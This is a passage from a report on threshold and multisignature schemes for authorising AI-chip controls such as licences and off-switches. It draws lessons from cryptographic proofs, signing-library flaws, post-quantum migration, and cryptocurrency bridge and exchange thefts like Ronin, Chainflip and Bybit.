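- Bacho, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Secure Partially Non-Interactive Threshold Schnorr Signatures in the AGM*, present ms-FROST, which keeps the two rounds and withstands k − 1 adaptive corruptions without the new assumption.
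- Baecker, Gerhart and colleagues (2025) achieve the same with FaFROST+, which can also identify a signer who spoils a signing.
- *Adaptively-Secure Three Round Threshold Schnorr from DL* (2026) relies only on the discrete logarithm problem, but needs a third round.

All three produce Schnorr signatures, so a group that began with FROST could probably switch to one of them without altering any chips.

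### What renewing the shares can and cannot do

An attacker might corrupt signers one after another over many years, which Brandão and Peralta call a mobile attack. The usual defence is to renew the shares, so that the attacker has to collect k of them between two renewals.

Share renewal works only if the signers delete their old shares. Old shares from the same period can still be combined, so forgotten backups from five signers, all made last spring, are enough to reconstruct the key. The signers also have to agree on who belongs to the group before they renew, which may be difficult when they suspect one of their members. Renewal also cannot cancel a signature the group has already issued.

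NIST's call for threshold schemes, written by Brandão and Peralta, requires different evidence for each kind of attack. Submissions must prove security against signers who break the protocol's rules. They need only a reasoned technical argument for security against adaptive attackers, and a discussion of how the group might recover from mobile attackers.

The call also permits some schemes a small chance of failure each time they run, up to about one in a trillion. For a group that signs once a week, that means one expected failure in 21 billion years. At the 2 billion licences a day that Petrie's off-switches might need, a failure could be expected after about 18 months. Brandão and Peralta suggest a stricter optional level, which would reduce the off-switch system's expected failures to about one every 25 million years. A scheme safe enough for approving treaty changes may therefore need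 different settings for issuing licences.

### Colluding signers and the problem of blame

Proofs of unforgeability do not cover cases in which k signers collude or somebody misleads them about what they are signing. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check every message so that they do not become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages", but what to check depends on the application.

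Investigators also cannot tell from a FROST signature who signed. In the toy example, the first and second signers produced the pair 76 and 10. The second and third would have produced the same pair if their random numbers had also added up to 9.

A multisignature identifies the signers to everyone. Under Boneh and Komlo's proposal for private accountability, outsiders cannot tell from the signature who took part, but the holder of a separate tracing key can. This gives the group another secret to guard and another party to trust. If the signers are governments, the tracer would know which of them had approved each licence. If the tracer lost the key or refused to use it, investigators would be no better off than with FROST. The chip also has to run a special signature check instead of the ordinary one.

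Traceable secret sharing is designed to identify signers who leak their shares. Suppose two members of a 5-of-9 group secretly sell a program that contains their shares and will reveal the key to any buyer who supplies three more. If the scheme is traceable, an investigator who obtains the program can test it and identify the two sellers. This requires larger shares and, again, a tracing key. It also works only if there are fewer than k sellers. Five members could reconstruct the key and sell that instead, and the key wouldn't identify them because any five members would reconstruct the same one.

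All of these methods identify keys, not the people who used them.

Porechna (2026), in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, proposes a design for holders of digital assets that records who approved and still uses a split secret. Each signer signs with their own ordinary key and contributes a piece of what Porechna calls a seal. The seal is the height of a secret line at a point calculated from the message. The signers hold the line in shares, and it takes k of them to calculate the height. A thief with k signing keys but no shares cannot produce the seal, provided the signers stored their keys and shares separately.

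Each line can be used for only one message, so whoever checks the seal needs a reliable record of which lines the group has already used. A blockchain can keep such a record for everyone, but keeping one consistent across a million chips, some of them offline, would be much harder.

### Flaws in signing software

In 2023 two security companies disclosed serious flaws in threshold versions of ECDSA, the signature method that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. Verichains (2023) listed nine affected libraries and products. In most of them, a single dishonest signer could have recovered the entire private key during what looked like normal signing. Any one member of a 5-of-9 group using such software could then have signed without the other eight.

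The faults were in how developers had implemented the published schemes. Some had used an ambiguous format for data that the signers had to check. Others, to save time, had taken shortcuts in a slow proof that each signer has to provide, which made the proof unreliable.

Auditors had already examined six of the nine, one of them three times. Auditors of BNB Chain's library, tss-lib, reported the ambiguous format in 2019 but rated it low severity, and the developers' fix that year did not remove the underlying cause. The same auditors reported it again in 2022 in another company's modified version. Multichain, THORChain, Threshold Network and Swingby also used modified versions of tss-lib, so their systems inherited the same weakness.

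By August 2023 the developers of five of the nine had fixed the flaws. Two had not, and one did not intend to because it no longer maintained the code. Verichains lists the ninth, Swingby, as fixed in one place and unfixed in another. THORChain, which held about $180 million of customers' money at the time, halted its whole network on 28 March after Verichains sent it a working demonstration. Verichains estimated that $8 billion or more was at risk across all affected systems, but it sells security audits and so had some interest in a high figure.

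Fireblocks (2023) announced a separate set of flaws, called BitForge, that affected more than 15 wallet providers, blockchains and open-source projects, including Coinbase, Zengo and Binance. All three had fixed their wallets by the time of the announcement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fireblocks researchers uncover ‘BitForge’ vulnerability affecting multiple crypto wallets* (2023). Fireblocks says its own competing product was unaffected because it includes the required checks on key material.

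A security proof can be correct and still not apply to a particular wallet. Recorded Future's *CVE-2023-33242* (2023) attributes one of the BitForge flaws to wallets that did not follow the proof's assumptions about what signers do after a failed signing. Fireblocks also found flaws in the academic papers that developers had been following, and the papers' authors have since revised them.

Coinbase and Zengo said that no customers had lost money, and neither Verichains nor Fireblocks described a theft that used these flaws. The lack of reported losses is only mildly reassuring, because Verichains says its attacks would have left no trace.

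For that reason, Verichains advised users to install the corrected software, assume that somebody might already have the private key, generate a new one and move their assets to it. Renewing the shares would not be enough, because the new shares would belong to the same key. The equivalent for AI chips would be to load a new public key onto every chip, which an update could do on flexHEG devices. The keys in Petrie's off-switches are fixed, so the authorities would have to either replace the chips or accept the risk that somebody had found the flaw earlier.

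Schnorr signatures are easier to split than ECDSA signatures, so FROST needs less of the machinery that went wrong in these libraries. But when NCC Group (2023) audited FROST software written for the Zcash Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency, it warned of potential forgeries that the other signers would not detect. The auditors also found that the software did not check whether a list of signers matched the group's threshold, which could have weakened the threshold's protection.

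The device that checks a signature can also fail, and no arrangement of signers can make up for a chip that accepts a bad signature. *DROIDCCT* (2026) tested cryptographic operations on Android devices at very large scale and found about 634,000 signatures that a device had accepted but that failed an outside check. Nearly all of them came from a software error in one old version of Android. Most of the remaining 13,000 or so came from low-end devices, and accidental hardware faults may be the cause. Very few devices had this problem.

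### What machine-checked proofs could add

Audits and tests cover only some of the situations software may encounter. In formal verification, programmers write a mathematical proof that their code follows its specification for every permitted input, and a computer checks the proof. This could have caught several of the errors above, such as the missing check on the list of signers, if the specification had required that check.

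The Zcash Foundation's software already contained formally verified arithmetic routines, called fiat-crypto. NCC Group found that one part of the software used these routines incorrectly, which voided their guarantee because the proof did not cover the code that called them. Formal verification also would not have corrected the errors Fireblocks found in the academic papers, because code can follow a faulty specification perfectly.

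For AI chips, the best place to start is probably the code or circuit that checks signatures. It is small, with only five steps in Petrie and Aarne's version, and engineers may be unable to repair it after the chip leaves the factory. The signers' software is larger and more complicated, but the signers can update it.

### Quantum computers and keys in silicon

A large enough quantum computer could solve the problems that RSA, ECDSA and FROST depend on. Nobody is known to have built one, but governments are already planning to replace these methods. Brandão and Peralta write that NIST intends to stop allowing them on their own by 2035. According to Porechna, a US executive order of June 2026 requires the federal government's most important systems to switch to quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031.

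AI chips with built-in controls are unlikely to be in wide use before about 2032. If they could check only RSA or Schnorr signatures, they would arrive just as the US government was abandoning those signatures.

Even without quantum computers, a method that is safe when engineers design a chip may become unsafe while the chip is still in use. RSA keys of 1,024 bits were once standard, but the shortest that NIST's call now lists is 3,072 bits. Unlike software, a circuit built for the shorter keys can't switch to longer ones.

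Switching to quantum-resistant signatures is harder for a threshold group than for a single signer. RSA and Schnorr signatures use ordinary arithmetic, so signers can each do part of the calculation and combine the results. One family of quantum-resistant signatures uses hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that partial results don't combine. Porechna cites a proof that no threshold scheme for these signatures can treat the hash function as a black box. The signers would have to compute its internal steps jointly, and she calls the overhead prohibitive.

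Signatures based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are more promising. ML-DSA is the main standard of this type. By October 2026, NIST had received 60 preliminary proposals for its threshold project, including three for threshold ML-DSA and at least two for hash-based signatures. The teams still have to submit full specifications and code. NIST first set a deadline of 19 October, but later said it would confirm the dates only after the last round of talks, which ended on 13 October. It expects to publish a first report in about 2027.

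In some of the new schemes, the numbers of signers needed for capture and lockout also add up differently. *LaTSEC* (2026), one of the lattice proposals, uses separate thresholds for unforgeability and for signing. Suppose a scheme needed seven of nine signers to sign, but five corrupt signers could forge a signature. Capture would take five signers and lockout three, a total of eight. In an ordinary 7-of-9 scheme, capture takes seven and lockout three, a total of ten. NIST's call requires teams to state which threshold applies to which property, so buyers should be able to see when the two thresholds differ.

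A multisignature avoids the difficulty of splitting a quantum-resistant key because each signer uses an ordinary ML-DSA key, but the signatures are large. The shortest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, so five take about 12,000 bytes, while a common type of Schnorr signature takes 64. The size would hardly matter for a firmware update every three months, but it could matter a great deal for a tiny circuit that checks a licence twice a day.

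The members of such a group could switch to the new keys one at a time, but the group would be weaker until all of them had switched. If two members of a 5-of-9 group still used old keys, an attacker with a quantum computer could forge their signatures and would need to corrupt only three others.

Designers who don't want to rely on one method could build chips that require both an old and a new type of signature, which NIST would still allow after 2035. A forger would then have to break both. But the group would have two sets of keys to look after, and losing either set would lock the chips.

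## Stolen keys: bridge thefts and shared software

The security proofs for threshold signatures assume that an attacker controls fewer than k signers. Thieves have robbed several cryptocurrency bridges by obtaining k genuine signatures, so the bridges paid out as designed. The thieves rarely had to find k separate weaknesses, because in some cases one company held most of the keys and in others every signer ran the same faulty software.

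### Several keys in one company

Ronin is a blockchain for the online game Axie Infinity. In early 2022 its bridge had nine validators, and any five of them could approve a withdrawal. On 23 March an attacker who controlled five took 173,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 25.5 million USDC (a token worth one dollar). Fortune (2022) put the loss at about $622 million.

Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators, so an attacker who got into its systems by deceiving an employee had four signatures. The fifth validator belonged to a separate organization, the Axie DAO. Ronin's *Back to Building* explains that Sky Mavis asked the DAO for help with a flood of users in November 2021, and the DAO let Sky Mavis sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody cancelled the permission. The attacker could therefore get all five signatures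 by breaching Sky Mavis alone, although the rule should have required at least two organizations to agree.

Nobody at Sky Mavis noticed the theft for six days. The company had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, and it found out only when a user complained that they couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether.

Sky Mavis then raised the threshold from five to eight. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), it had originally chosen five because some validators kept getting stuck or falling behind the rest of the blockchain. That problem matters more under the new rule, since two stuck validators are enough to lock an 8-of-9 bridge. Sky Mavis also replaced its own validators, planned to have a person approve very large withdrawals, and promised to repay users, partly with $150 million from investors.

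Ronin's team called the small number of validators the "root cause" and set a long-term goal of more than 100. That diagnosis looks incomplete. If Sky Mavis had run 40 of 90 validators and held permission to sign for ten more, an attacker would have needed 50 signatures but could have got them all by compromising Sky Mavis alone.

Three months later, on 23 June 2022, thieves took about $100 million ($97 million according to CertiK's *Harmony Incident Analysis*) from Horizon, the Harmony blockchain's bridge. The bridge needed only two signatures, out of five according to the security company Halborn and out of four according to The Defiant's *Harmony Hit by $100M Hack in Latest Exploit of Cross-Chain Bridges*. The Defiant's article also recalls that an investor known as Apedev had publicly warned in April that two compromised signers would be enough for a nine-figure theft.

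The low threshold was only part of the problem, because a single organization also looked after the keys. In an update that Security Affairs reproduced, Harmony said that it had stored the keys itself, with two layers of encryption. It also said that no single machine had access to more than one key in readable form, but the attacker still decrypted several.

Blockworks' *Harmony's Cross-Chain Horizon Bridge Hacked for $100M* reports that Harmony stopped the bridge the same day. Harmony then raised the threshold on the Ethereum side to 4-of-5, according to a company statement quoted by two pseudonymous writers, Royalty#3684 and hamzat_iii#5660. The change forces a thief to decrypt two more keys, which adds little protection against someone who can already decrypt any key the company stores.

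AFX Trade, a cryptocurrency derivatives exchange, had a higher threshold but still lost $24.15 million on 22 July 2026. Its bridge had seven validators with 10,000 votes between them, and a withdrawal needed two thirds of the votes, or 6,667. The attacker had five validators' keys, worth 7,142 votes. In practice the rule was probably close to 5-of-7, because 7,142 is almost exactly five sevenths of 10,000, although Halborn describes the votes as unequally distributed.

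AFX has not explained how the attacker got the keys. Rekt's anonymous account, *AFX Trade*, cites the security firm QuillAudits, which noted that the validators had not changed since the bridge opened and inferred that somebody had compromised their signing system. The Block's *Arbitrum protocol AFX Trade hit by $24 million bridge exploit* (2026) quotes a statement in which AFX called the bridge "AFX-operated". This description is consistent with one company having run all seven validators, but does not prove that one did.

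States are already among the attackers. Ligon (2022) reports in *North Korean hackers were behind the $100 million Harmony crypto heist* that the FBI attributed the Ronin theft to the Lazarus Group, a hacking organization backed by North Korea, and that the analysis firm Elliptic traced the Harmony theft to the same group. Investigators have also provisionally linked the AFX theft to North Korean hackers. A chip-licensing group would have to expect opponents at least this capable.

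### One library behind every share

In a true threshold scheme with many independent operators, no company holds enough shares to sign alone. Two such networks still lost money in 2026 because all their validators relied on the same code.

The first was THORChain, the network that had halted in 2023 after Verichains demonstrated a flaw in its signing software. In May 2026 it lost about $10 million from a vault whose private key was split into shares among its validators. According to THORChain, the attacker joined as an ordinary validator and exploited three flaws in the signing library to learn the other validators' shares. One dishonest signer obtained the whole key, so the threshold gave no protection.

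The library was an old, modified copy of tss-lib, the BNB Chain library whose flaws had caused trouble in 2023. The developers of the original had fixed two of the flaws in August 2023 and the third in 2024, but THORChain had not adopted the fixes. Its security team had considered each flaw separately and concluded that none was worth an emergency upgrade. In late 2025 the team rechecked the attacks published in 2023 and concluded that they would not work on its version. It preferred to spend its effort on a planned move to a simpler signing method.

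Blockworks says fixes for this class of attack had existed for nearly three years and THORChain never adopted them. THORChain responds that nobody had published, or found in an audit, the way the three flaws could be combined. Both accounts can be true. But experts had twice rated serious problems in tss-lib as minor. One was an ambiguous data format that auditors rated as low severity, which turned out to expose whole keys.

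AI may make old code like this more dangerous by reducing the work needed to search it for flaws. THORChain's team tried to reproduce the attack with the best AI models available, but still needed two expert cryptographers working around the clock alongside the models. The $4.7 million theft from Secret Network's bridge may have been less demanding. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026) reports that the attackers used AI tools to exploit ageing code, but an AI system wrote that summary, which gives few details.

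### The Chainflip theft

Chainflip also lets people swap coins between blockchains, and its signing group was closer than those of the older bridges to what chip designers have in mind. White, who keeps a public record of cryptocurrency failures, describes 150 validators who each held a share of the signing key. Every signature needed 100 of them, and the network replaced the key every three days. Chainflip signed with FROST, and *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (Trail of Bits, 2024) describes a professional review of its FROST code.

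On 21 November 2026 an attacker took about $12.6 million, nearly everything in Chainflip's Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults. The signatures on the withdrawals were valid, but the network had never requested them from its validators.

Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the theft to a flaw in a third-party networking library used in the validators' software. Validators accept connections from any registered candidate, because candidates must communicate with the current group before joining it. The attacker registered with the minimum deposit and never became an active validator. Chainflip believes the attacker used the flaw to get into validators' machines and copy their key shares. It published this as the first part of its findings and cautioned that it had not fully confirmed some steps.

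If the threshold was 100, the attacker must have copied at least 100 shares. The validators ran the same software, so one weakness was enough. Finding a different weakness in each of 100 machines would have been much harder. The flaw was outside the signing code, so neither the proofs for FROST nor a perfect audit of the FROST software would have revealed it.

Replacing the key every three days did not help either. The attacker registered at 11:00 on 20 November, and the first bitcoin left the vault less than 20 hours later. Regular renewal hinders an attacker who corrupts signers one by one, but it does little against a flaw that exposes all of them at once. Until the signers repair the software, whoever copied the old shares can copy the new ones the same way.

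The response took most of the morning. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* supplies the last two times in this table, and the others come from the company:

| Time on 21 November (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:41 | The attacker takes 122.9 bitcoin |
| 06:49 | An automatic monitor posts a warning to an internal channel |
| 07:11 | The attacker empties the Ethereum vault |
| 07:41 | A team member raises the alarm |
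| 08:22 | New keys come into use |
| 08:53 | The Ethereum vault switches to its new key |
| 11:24 | The attacker takes the last 10.5 bitcoin with the old key |

The monitor had produced false alarms during testing, so Chainflip had not yet connected it to the system that alerts staff. A quicker start could at best have saved the last 10.5 bitcoin, so the times do not support Onchain Diary's claim that the resulting 52-minute gap was the most expensive part of the incident. After the alarm, the team took 72 minutes to switch the Ethereum vault to a new key. At the same pace, a team starting at 06:49 would have finished at 08:01, 50 minutes after the attacker had emptied that vault.

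The attacker could still take those coins three hours after the network had replaced its keys because bitcoin at an old address stays under the old key until somebody moves it. AI chips would have a similar weakness. After a licensing group replaced a stolen key, the old key would keep working on every chip without the update, and an owner who had bought forged licences would have good reason not to install it.

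On 27 November Chainflip was still working out which users had lost money and how much, according to EconoTimes' *Chainflip Quantifies $12.6 Million Vault Theft, Treatment Terms Unpublished* (2026).

### Losses without a stolen signing key

Shared software can also defeat a group whose keys are all safe. In the Liquid Network, a federation of operators holds bitcoin for users, and the network issues a matching token, L-BTC. On 6 September 2026, about 4,000 bitcoin worth $320 million, roughly 95% of the reserves, left the federation's wallet.

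Blockstream, which supplies Liquid's technology, said that nobody had compromised any key, as The Hacker News' *Liquid Hackers Return 3,400 Bitcoin Taken via Elements Bug* (2026) reports. The withdrawal had passed through the authorization key of one member, SideSwap. SideSwap said a bug in Elements, the software Liquid runs on, had created the L-BTC that the takers exchanged for real bitcoin. The operators' systems presumably treated these tokens as genuine and therefore the withdrawal as valid. Adding more operators would not have helped if they all ran Elements.

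The people who took the bitcoin described themselves as well-meaning security researchers. They returned 3,400 the next day, after Blockstream told them it had repaired its systems, but kept 598.5.

An attacker can also benefit from a change to the number of approvals required. Before a $292 million theft from Kelp, a cryptocurrency service, its bridge had gone from requiring two verifiers to one, according to The Defiant's summary of findings by LayerZero, whose technology Kelp used. LayerZero attributes the attack to North Korean hackers and has since made 3-of-3 the default. Kelp says LayerZero had approved the weaker setting. In a flexHEG device, where an update can change k, temporarily lowering k to get through an emergency could likewise help an attacker.

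The AFX theft was the largest of three within 24 hours in July, which together came to $35.55 million, according to bne IntelliNews' *Three crypto protocols lose $35.55mn in day of bridge exploits* (2026). The other victims were Verus and B² Network. Thompson (2026), in *Bridge Admin Keys Are Becoming the Real Consensus Layer*, attributes the Verus loss to a repeated error in the bridge's logic and reports that the B² Network attacker seized the authority to upgrade a contract that held users' deposits. Thompson's account is second-hand, so its details need confirming. If they are right, the B² attacker had the same kind of power as a thief with a chipmaker's firmware key, who can bypass the signature requirement by replacing the program that counts signatures.

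### Signing devices from one supplier

Many proposals would keep signers' keys in dedicated hardware, such as the hardware security modules in Petrie's off-switch design or the plug-in keys in *Governable AI*. These devices protect a key from a compromised computer, but the signers must then trust whoever made and delivered the device.

In October 2026 thieves emptied more than 300 cryptocurrency wallets whose owners used hardware from Ledger, a well-known manufacturer. White puts the losses at $86 million to $93 million in *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets*. Ledger said the devices appeared to have come from one reseller, CryptoBilis, which operates in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, and that at least one device contained an unauthorized implant. Outside researchers who opened affected devices found added parts that captured and transmitted the owners'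 recovery phrases (the words that can be used to rebuild a wallet's keys).

These thefts show that somebody can tamper with signing devices on their way to hundreds of buyers without the buyers noticing. They are not examples of a threshold failing, because each wallet had a single owner and belonged to no k-of-n group. But if five members of a 5-of-9 group had bought their devices from that reseller, one tampered shipment could have exposed enough keys for a capture.

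Government signers would probably inspect their devices more carefully than private investors do. But few companies make certified security modules, and a licensing group that required every signer to use the same certified model would give them all the same supplier.

### How widely a group can share software

In all these cases n counted keys, while the attacker's task depended on how many different operators, programs and suppliers stood behind them.

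| Theft | Approvals needed | What the signers shared | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin | 5 of 9 | one company's systems, plus a leftover permission | $622 million |
| Harmony | 2 of 5 | one company's key storage | about $100 million |
| THORChain | k of one vault's validators | an outdated signing library | about $10 million |
| AFX | about 5 of 7 | unknown | $24 million |
| Chainflip | 100 of 150 | a networking library | $12.6 million |

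A group's signing threshold limits how many members can safely share software. Suppose nine governments run a 5-of-9 group, and five of them use the same signing program. A flaw in that program exposes five keys, enough to capture the group. If the governments find the flaw first and switch the program off, only four signers remain, and the group is locked out until engineers repair the program.

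To survive either event, the group must have at most k − 1 signers running any one program, so that a flaw in that program does not lead to a capture. It must also have at most n − k signers running any one program, so that the others can still sign while that program is switched off. In a 5-of-9 group, both limits are four. Two programs could then cover only eight of the nine signers, so the group needs at least three programs.

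Under Chainflip's 100-of-150 rule, the limits are 99 and 50, which would have required three programs with exactly 50 validators each. Under an 8-of-9 rule like Ronin's, they are seven and one, so all nine validators would need different software. A higher threshold makes capture by separate thefts harder but makes a shared fault more likely to stop the group.

The same limits apply to operators and suppliers. Ronin's original arrangement was just acceptable, since Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, the most the limit allows. A forgotten permission then gave it a fifth, which put it over the limit.

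The limits are harder to meet than the number of different programs suggests, because different programs often contain the same parts. Three separate versions of Chainflip's signing software would not have protected it if all three had used the same networking library. Signers in a threshold scheme must also follow the same protocol to work together, so they share any error in its specification. Members of a multisignature group can use unrelated software and even different signature methods, provided the chip can check every method used.

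### Which safeguards helped

The THORChain theft is the best evidence that separation can limit a loss. THORChain divides its users' money among several vaults with different keys, and the attacker emptied only one. Vaults for Solana and other blockchains that use a different signature method were not exposed to the flaws. THORChain is considering vaults that need two signatures from unrelated methods, so that a thief would have to break both.

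The division into vaults may have worked mainly because attacking a second vault was expensive. The thief would have needed to stake hundreds of thousands of dollars of their own money on another validator, and THORChain suspects that they couldn't afford it. A government could afford it. At Chainflip, separate Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults did not contain the damage, presumably because the same machines held shares of both keys. Petrie's suggestion of different keys for different batches of chips would have the same limitation if one set of machines signed for every batch.

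AFX's bridge waited 200 seconds before paying so that someone could object, but nobody did. The company made no public statement until about three hours after the first outside alert. At Chainflip it took an hour for a person to raise the alarm, and at Ronin it took six days. A delay helps only if it is longer than the time someone needs to notice the problem and act, which in these cases means hours at least and sometimes a week.

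Chip designers could accept a long delay for some approvals. If chips adopted new rules only a week after the signatures were published, the honest signers would have time to spot and challenge a captured update, although urgent security repairs would also have to wait. A week's delay wouldn't work for a licence that a chip needs twice a day.

Another common remedy is to limit the size of withdrawals, and Ronin adopted a version of this after the theft. Petrie's licences already do the equivalent for chips, since each covers one chip for a few days at most. If a group signs a single licence by mistake, the damage ends when the licence expires, but a thief who holds the key can sign another. A cap on the total number of licences would restrain such a thief only if the chips or another independent system enforced it, because a thief can sign outside the network and bypass its controls, as Chainflip's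 attacker did.

White notes in *Blockstream pauses Liquid Network* that disabling the machines that connect Liquid to Bitcoin limited the attackers' ability to cash out, and Blockstream also asked exchanges to pause deposits and withdrawals of L-BTC. But the return of the 3,400 bitcoin depended on the people who had taken them. A wrongful AI training run would leave nothing equivalent to give back, and investors could not reimburse the loss as Sky Mavis's did.

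### What the cases leave out

Failed attacks on signing groups are rarely reported. Sky Mavis said that its employees faced constant phishing attempts, one of which succeeded, and most other bridges must face similar attempts. A company that stops an attacker has little reason to publish the details and may prefer that nobody knows how close the attacker came. The thresholds in these thefts ranged from 2 to 100, so a high threshold doesn't guarantee security, but we can't tell from these cases how many thefts high thresholds prevented.

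Much of the evidence also comes from the victims and their suppliers, who each have an interest in avoiding blame. THORChain stresses the attacker's sophistication, SideSwap blames Elements, and LayerZero and Kelp disagree about who approved the weaker rule. Where nobody has published a cause, as at AFX, outsiders can see which keys signed but not how many organizations guarded them.

These thefts also tell us little about signers who rarely sign. Bridge validators have to answer customers within minutes, so they keep their keys on machines that are always connected. A group that approved new chip rules four times a year could keep its keys offline and bring them out under guard, which would remove the route that Chainflip's attacker used. The bridge cases are a fairly close comparison for a group that issued thousands of licences a second, because it would also have to keep its keys online.

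## Deceived signers: valid approvals for the wrong action

A group that signs only a few times a year can keep its keys offline and under guard, but the signers still rely on information about what they are signing. If an attacker tampers with that information, the signers may approve an action they never intended. The attacker then has k valid signatures without stealing a key.

The toy RSA key shows why the signature check can't catch this. Suppose a signer wants to approve the message "2". A tampered computer displays a 2 but sends a 3 to the device that holds the private key, 7. The device raises 3 to the 7th power, which gives 2,187, and divides by 33. The remainder, 9, is the signature. To check it, a chip raises 9 to the 3rd power, which gives 729, and divides by 33. The remainder is 3, so the signature is valid for the message "3", and the chip has no information about what was on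 the screen.

### Bybit

On 21 February 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion, then the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Its staff were making a routine transfer from a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline, to an internet-connected wallet. At least three signers had to approve the transfer, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). They approved it through Safe{Wallet}, a widely used service for shared wallets run by another company.

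Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* relays his account that all the signers saw the correct destination on Safe's genuine website. But they had signed an upgrade to the program that controlled the wallet. The upgrade gave control to the attacker, who took 401,347 ether.

The false information came from Safe. The wallet's team said in a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) that attackers had compromised a developer's machine and used it to propose a disguised transaction. Bybit also said that the attackers had used a Safe developer's credentials to "totally deceive signers". Two security firms hired by Bybit, Verichains and Sygnia, found no sign of a break-in at Bybit. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* calls the theft a supply chain compromise, meaning that the attackers reached their victim through a supplier.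 A higher threshold would have made little difference if the additional signers had used the same website.

Outside reviewers found no flaws in Safe's source code. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that the attackers had altered the code running on the website. Auditors could have read all of the published code without finding the change.

The signers approved the transaction on hardware wallets, small devices whose own screens gave them another way to check it. Communications of the ACM reports that they did not check the full details there, which engineers call blind signing. Carelessness may be only part of the explanation, since hardware wallets often display a complicated transaction as a long code that few people could interpret.

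The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blames the theft on a North Korean operation it calls TraderTraitor. Bybit moved most of its remaining funds out of its Safe wallets on the day of the theft. Safe rebuilt its systems, replaced its credentials and promised to lead an industry-wide effort to make transactions easier to verify. It called verification an "ecosystem-wide challenge", so it evidently did not think its own repairs had solved the problem.

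### WazirX, Radiant and Drift

The Indian exchange WazirX lost about $230 million on 18 July 2024. Its wallet had six signers, five from WazirX and one from Liminal, a company that helped it look after customers' assets. According to PYMNTS, a transaction typically needed three approvals from WazirX and one from Liminal, so both companies had to agree. WazirX also kept a list of permitted destinations.

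WazirX said that its signers saw one transaction on Liminal's interface but signed another, and it suspected that the one they signed gave the attacker control of the wallet. Liminal denied that anyone had breached its platform. Inc42's *WazirX Hack* reports that a third-party forensic review cleared Liminal, while Inc42's *WazirX's Crypto Heist* describes a preliminary WazirX investigation that traced the attack to Liminal's infrastructure. WazirX's investigators also said that Liminal's systems should have blocked the transaction because its destination was not on the list of allowed destinations. Under either account, the theft succeeded despite a rule that required approval from a second company.

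At Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending service, attackers tampered with the signers' own computers. Halborn's *Explained* puts the loss in October 2024 at about $53 million. Malware displayed legitimate transactions while sending malicious ones to the hardware wallets. The attackers also exploited the fact that transactions sometimes fail, so signing again seems normal. Radiant used a 3-of-11 rule, and Halborn points out that having eleven signers gave the attackers more people to target.

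Safe's website worked normally in the Radiant case. ChainCatcher's *Safe responds to the blind signature security incident and recommends multi-device signing* reports that Safe's team afterwards recommended using signing devices from different makers. The security firm QuillAudits thinks that decoding the transaction on a clean second device would have shown that it transferred ownership of the lending pools.

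On 1 April 2026, an attacker stole about $295 million from Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain. Any two of the five members of Drift's Security Council could approve changes to the service. According to BlockSec, the attacker prepared on the blockchain for weeks, induced two members to sign in advance, held the signed instructions until a convenient moment, and then took control with two transactions in quick succession. Four Pillars' *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* reports that, about nine days before the theft, the attacker had created four accounts that allowed signed instructions to be used later.

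How the attacker misled Drift's signers is less certain than in the Bybit case. Drift said the approvals "most likely" came from social engineering (manipulating people) or disguised transaction data, according to wublock's *Drift Loses $285 Million*. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) reports that Drift attributed the attack to a North Korean group and notes a link to the Radiant theft.

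| Theft | Approvals needed | Where the false information came from | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WazirX | 4 of 6 | disputed | about $230 million |
| Radiant | 3 of 11 | the signers' own computers | about $53 million |
| Bybit | at least 3 | the shared wallet service | about $1.5 billion |
| Drift | 2 of 5 | not established | about $295 million |

In at least three of these thefts, and probably at WazirX too, the signers approved a change in who controlled the assets rather than a large payment to the thief. The thief then needed no further help from them. A limit on payment size would not have caught such a change. The equivalent for AI chips is a flexHEG update that replaces the list of authorized signers.

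### When a machine signs

If a group issues thousands of licences a second, machines have to sign them, and there is no person to deceive. An attacker could still get valid signatures from the machines, as the theft of about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 suggests. Heffernan (2026) reports in *Binance* that the exchange found no evidence that its keys had leaked, and that the analysis firm TRM Labs found that the exchange's wallets had produced valid signatures for the attacker.

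The attackers had spent months getting into employees' computers. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that they then used stolen staff credentials to request transfers from Binance's internal signing service. The service signed the transfers. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, writes that the attackers emptied five wallets of one currency, XRP, within four minutes.

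Almost $400 million had left through the signing service when Binance began investigating, and another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left after that. The company said it lost time because it had to work out on the spot how to revoke access. By 3 November, Binance and other platforms had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. The FBI again blamed TraderTraitor, an accusation North Korea denies.

Although this was not a failure of a k-of-n group, an intruder with a registry employee's password could likewise get nine signing machines to approve a false request if they all relied on that registry. Each machine would need a way to check the request that did not depend on the password. The operators would also need to have practised shutting the machines down.

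### How well people detect deception

Most of the controlled evidence about deceived employees concerns phishing, in which someone sends a fraudulent message to get a password or install malware. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing messages over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. Trained employees fell for the messages only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Failure rates varied far more by message, from under 2% to about 30%.

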